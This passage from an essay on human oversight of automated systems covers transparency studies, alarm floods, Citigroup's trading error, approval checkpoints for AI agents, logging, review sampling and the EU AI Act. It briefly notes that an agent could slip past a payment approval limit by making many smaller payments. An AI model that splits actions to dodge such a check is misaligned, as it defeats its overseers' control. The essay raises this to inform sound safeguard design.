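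Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, report that adding information about uncertainty to a display didn't increase people's trust any further. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, reviewed five early studies and found that they disagreed about this. In one, trust rose only when the display included uncertainty, while in another it rose when the display gave the machine's reasons but not when it showed uncertainty. Showing reasons generally improved performance, but in some studies adding more information beyond that made it worse.

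The reviews also differ on whether transparency works overall. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found 17 suitable experiments, about half of them military. They describe a promising effect, without extra workload, for people who respond to a machine's proposals or supervise it, but they don't extend that conclusion to people who only monitor. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies statistically and couldn't conclude that transparency improves performance on average. The benefit may depend on the task, so this result doesn't show that transparency has no effect.

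Telling people to be careful seems to do little. In the experiment in *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants whose trust didn't match the program's performance were told to take their time and check the display. This instruction didn't make them more accurate, although transparency did.

Explanations probably help a person who has some information of her own and half a minute to judge one proposal. There is much less evidence that they guard against rare errors in a system she only watches, so removing a hard limit because the display has improved would be unwise.

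### How many alarms can a person handle?

Chemical plants and power stations have long had too many alarms. Under ISA-18.2, a standard for alarm systems in such plants, about one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable for one operator, and about two every ten minutes is the most an operator can manage over a long period. More than ten in ten minutes is an alarm flood. The guide EEMUA 191 gives similar figures. If each alarm takes three minutes to deal with, two alarms take up six of every ten minutes, but ten alarms create thirty minutes of work.

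Citigroup's trading system produced 284 alerts in six seconds, one for each order above $25 million. The team that normally watched for them was on leave and had handed over the task at 08:48, eight minutes before the mistake, to a desk that mainly watched clients' orders. Staff there noticed the market falling, phoned other desks and read the news to find out why, but didn't connect the fall with the alerts on their own system.

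The system showed that the alerts came from one trader, but it listed them separately. A single alert reading "one trader, 284 sell orders, $189 billion" would have been shorter and much harder to miss. Designers can group alerts by cause and put the most dangerous first.

An incident in May 2018 had already shown the need for this. A client's request required Citigroup to buy and sell the same shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both because they were too large. Staff saw the alert for the purchase and resent part of that order, but didn't see the alert for the sale until after the closing auction. The purchase alone pushed up the price, and the bank lost $2.7 million when the price fell back. According to the PRA, the monitoring tool neither ranked alerts by size nor linked related orders, so staff worked through the alerts one by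 one.

Filtering alarms can hide the problem too. A second Citigroup team's system filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders on the day of the mistaken basket. The team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled everything, and followed up four hours later. A filter can safely drop repeated messages if it keeps the count and the total value, because 234 suspensions in a few minutes are themselves a warning.

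An alarm should also require someone to respond. ISA-18.2 includes this in its definition, so a message that needs no response belongs in a log. Citigroup's 284 messages were "information alerts", which stopped nothing by themselves, and Knight Capital's 97 warning emails had no effect. Sending a message faster won't help if nobody has decided in advance who must respond to it and how.

### Pausing only the actions that need approval

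Unlike an automated car, an AI agent can often wait for a person to respond. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps of 6 seconds each, and its user takes 5 minutes to answer a request. If the agent asks before every step, the job takes more than eight hours instead of 10 minutes. If only two steps need approval, the job takes 20 minutes, or less if the agent can work on other parts while it waits.

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a design in which developers describe an application as a network of agents, tools, data sources and checkpoints. At a checkpoint, execution pauses until a person gives permission or supplies missing information. A separate document sets out everything the application may do (its "behavioral envelope"). Other software enforces those limits, so the design doesn't rely on the agents to restrain themselves. The researchers built a prototype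 that demonstrates some of these mechanisms, which is evidence that software can enforce such limits, but not that people will make good decisions at the checkpoints.

Deciding which actions should pause for approval is harder than building the pause. A good place to start is whether an action can be undone, since reading a file does no lasting damage but sending a payment may. The application also needs a limit on the total, because an agent can do harm through many small actions. If only payments above $1,000 need approval, an agent could make fifty payments of $900 without asking, much as Citigroup's basket got past the limits on single orders.

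Approval can also come too late to be valid. If a user approves a payment two hours after the agent asked, the account balance or the invoice may have changed. The software should recheck both after she answers, and ask her again if either differs from what she saw.

### After the action

People who review a decision need a log of the inputs as they stood when the system made it. Once Citigroup's price feed was working again, anyone who repeated the trader's check would have seen $444 billion and wondered how the trader could have missed it. To understand the mistake, they would have needed a record showing that the price was −1 at the time. A useful log also contains the time and source of each input, the software version and settings, what the person saw on screen, and what they did.

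Numerical readings take up little space. A controller that stores 20 readings of 8 bytes each, 50 times a second, fills about 0.7 gigabytes a day. Video takes up far more, so a car might keep only the last minute of it and save that minute permanently when something unusual happens.

Reversing an action can limit the damage if the system allows it. After the 2010 flash crash, US exchanges cancelled trades made at prices at least 60 percent above or below those just before the worst of the fall. But reversing a trade can hurt someone who has since relied on it, for instance by selling the shares on. Designers can avoid some of this harm by making actions reversible for a short time. A program can hold an email for 30 seconds before sending it, or move deleted files to a folder instead of erasing them. Citigroup's program similarly left time to cancel, because it spread its orders over the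 day. When the trader cancelled them after 14 minutes, less than 1 percent of the $189 billion had been sold, partly because of the automatic suspensions.

When there are too many decisions to review, people can check a random sample. If a fraction $p$ of decisions are wrong, the chance that a sample of $n$ contains at least one error is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95 percent chance, the sample needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

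If 1 percent of decisions are wrong, a reviewer who recognises every error she looks at must check 299 decisions to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. If she recognises only 60 percent of them, she must check 498. If a perfect reviewer finds no errors in 300 decisions, that is good evidence that the error rate is below 1 percent, but she would usually also find none if the rate were one in a thousand.

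Random samples are nearly useless for finding rare disasters. If one decision in a million is catastrophic, a reviewer needs to check about 3 million decisions for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. At 30 seconds each, that takes 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work, and people would probably notice the catastrophe itself before then.

One alternative is to test each safeguard separately. If three independent safeguards each fail once in 100 times, all three fail together only once in a million. Nobody could measure a rate that low directly, but a few hundred deliberate tests of each safeguard would give a rough estimate of how often it fails. Multiplying those rates works only if the safeguards fail independently. At Citigroup, the missing price disabled both the trader's check and the warning about the basket, so multiplying their failure rates would have greatly underestimated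 the chance of both failing. Testers therefore also need to remove or corrupt one input at a time and count how many safeguards fail as a result.

Another method is to investigate near misses and review every decision that reached a limit or used old data. A small random sample is still worth reviewing too, because it can reveal kinds of error nobody thought to look for.

### What the law requires

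Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves strangely, and interpret its output. She must also be able to ignore or reverse that output and stop the system safely. Under the Act, she should also stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output.

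These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

Even then, Article 14 won't cover most of the fast systems described so far. The Act excludes military systems, leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety rules, and doesn't list share trading as a high-risk use. Its treatment of an AI agent depends on the agent's task. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, while one that writes code usually has lighter duties. In early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance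 specifically about agents, and the technical standard for logging and human oversight was still a draft. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

A company could meet Article 14 in name only. If a recruitment program had a display like Citigroup's, with hundreds of warnings in one box and a button to cancel everything, the overseer would be informed and able to stop the program, but she would still approve almost anything. The word "effectively" in Article 14 should rule this out, but for most of the listed uses the provider assesses its own system. The Act requires employers and other users to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but sets no minimum time per decision. A company would give much better evidence of effective oversight by publishing how many deliberately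 inserted errors its overseers catch.

The logging duty has a similar gap. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and their users must generally keep the logs for at least six months. But except for certain biometric systems, the Act doesn't specify which inputs must be logged. A company might therefore log every decision its system makes without recording the information needed to explain them.

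EU rules on algorithmic trading are more precise. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires trading firms to monitor their algorithms in real time and generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. Firms must also have a way to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once and a process for acting on alerts as soon as possible. UK law contained the same rules in 2022.

Citigroup's first alerts probably met the five-second deadline, since all 284 appeared within six seconds of the first order reaching the trading system. But the sales went on for almost 14 minutes. The bank sold an average of about $8 million of shares every five seconds, so a prompt response to the first alerts would have prevented nearly all the damage. The regulation requires alerts within five seconds but a response only "as soon as possible". Regulators could test the response as well, by sending a false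 order through a copy of the system without warning and timing how long the staff on duty take to stop it.
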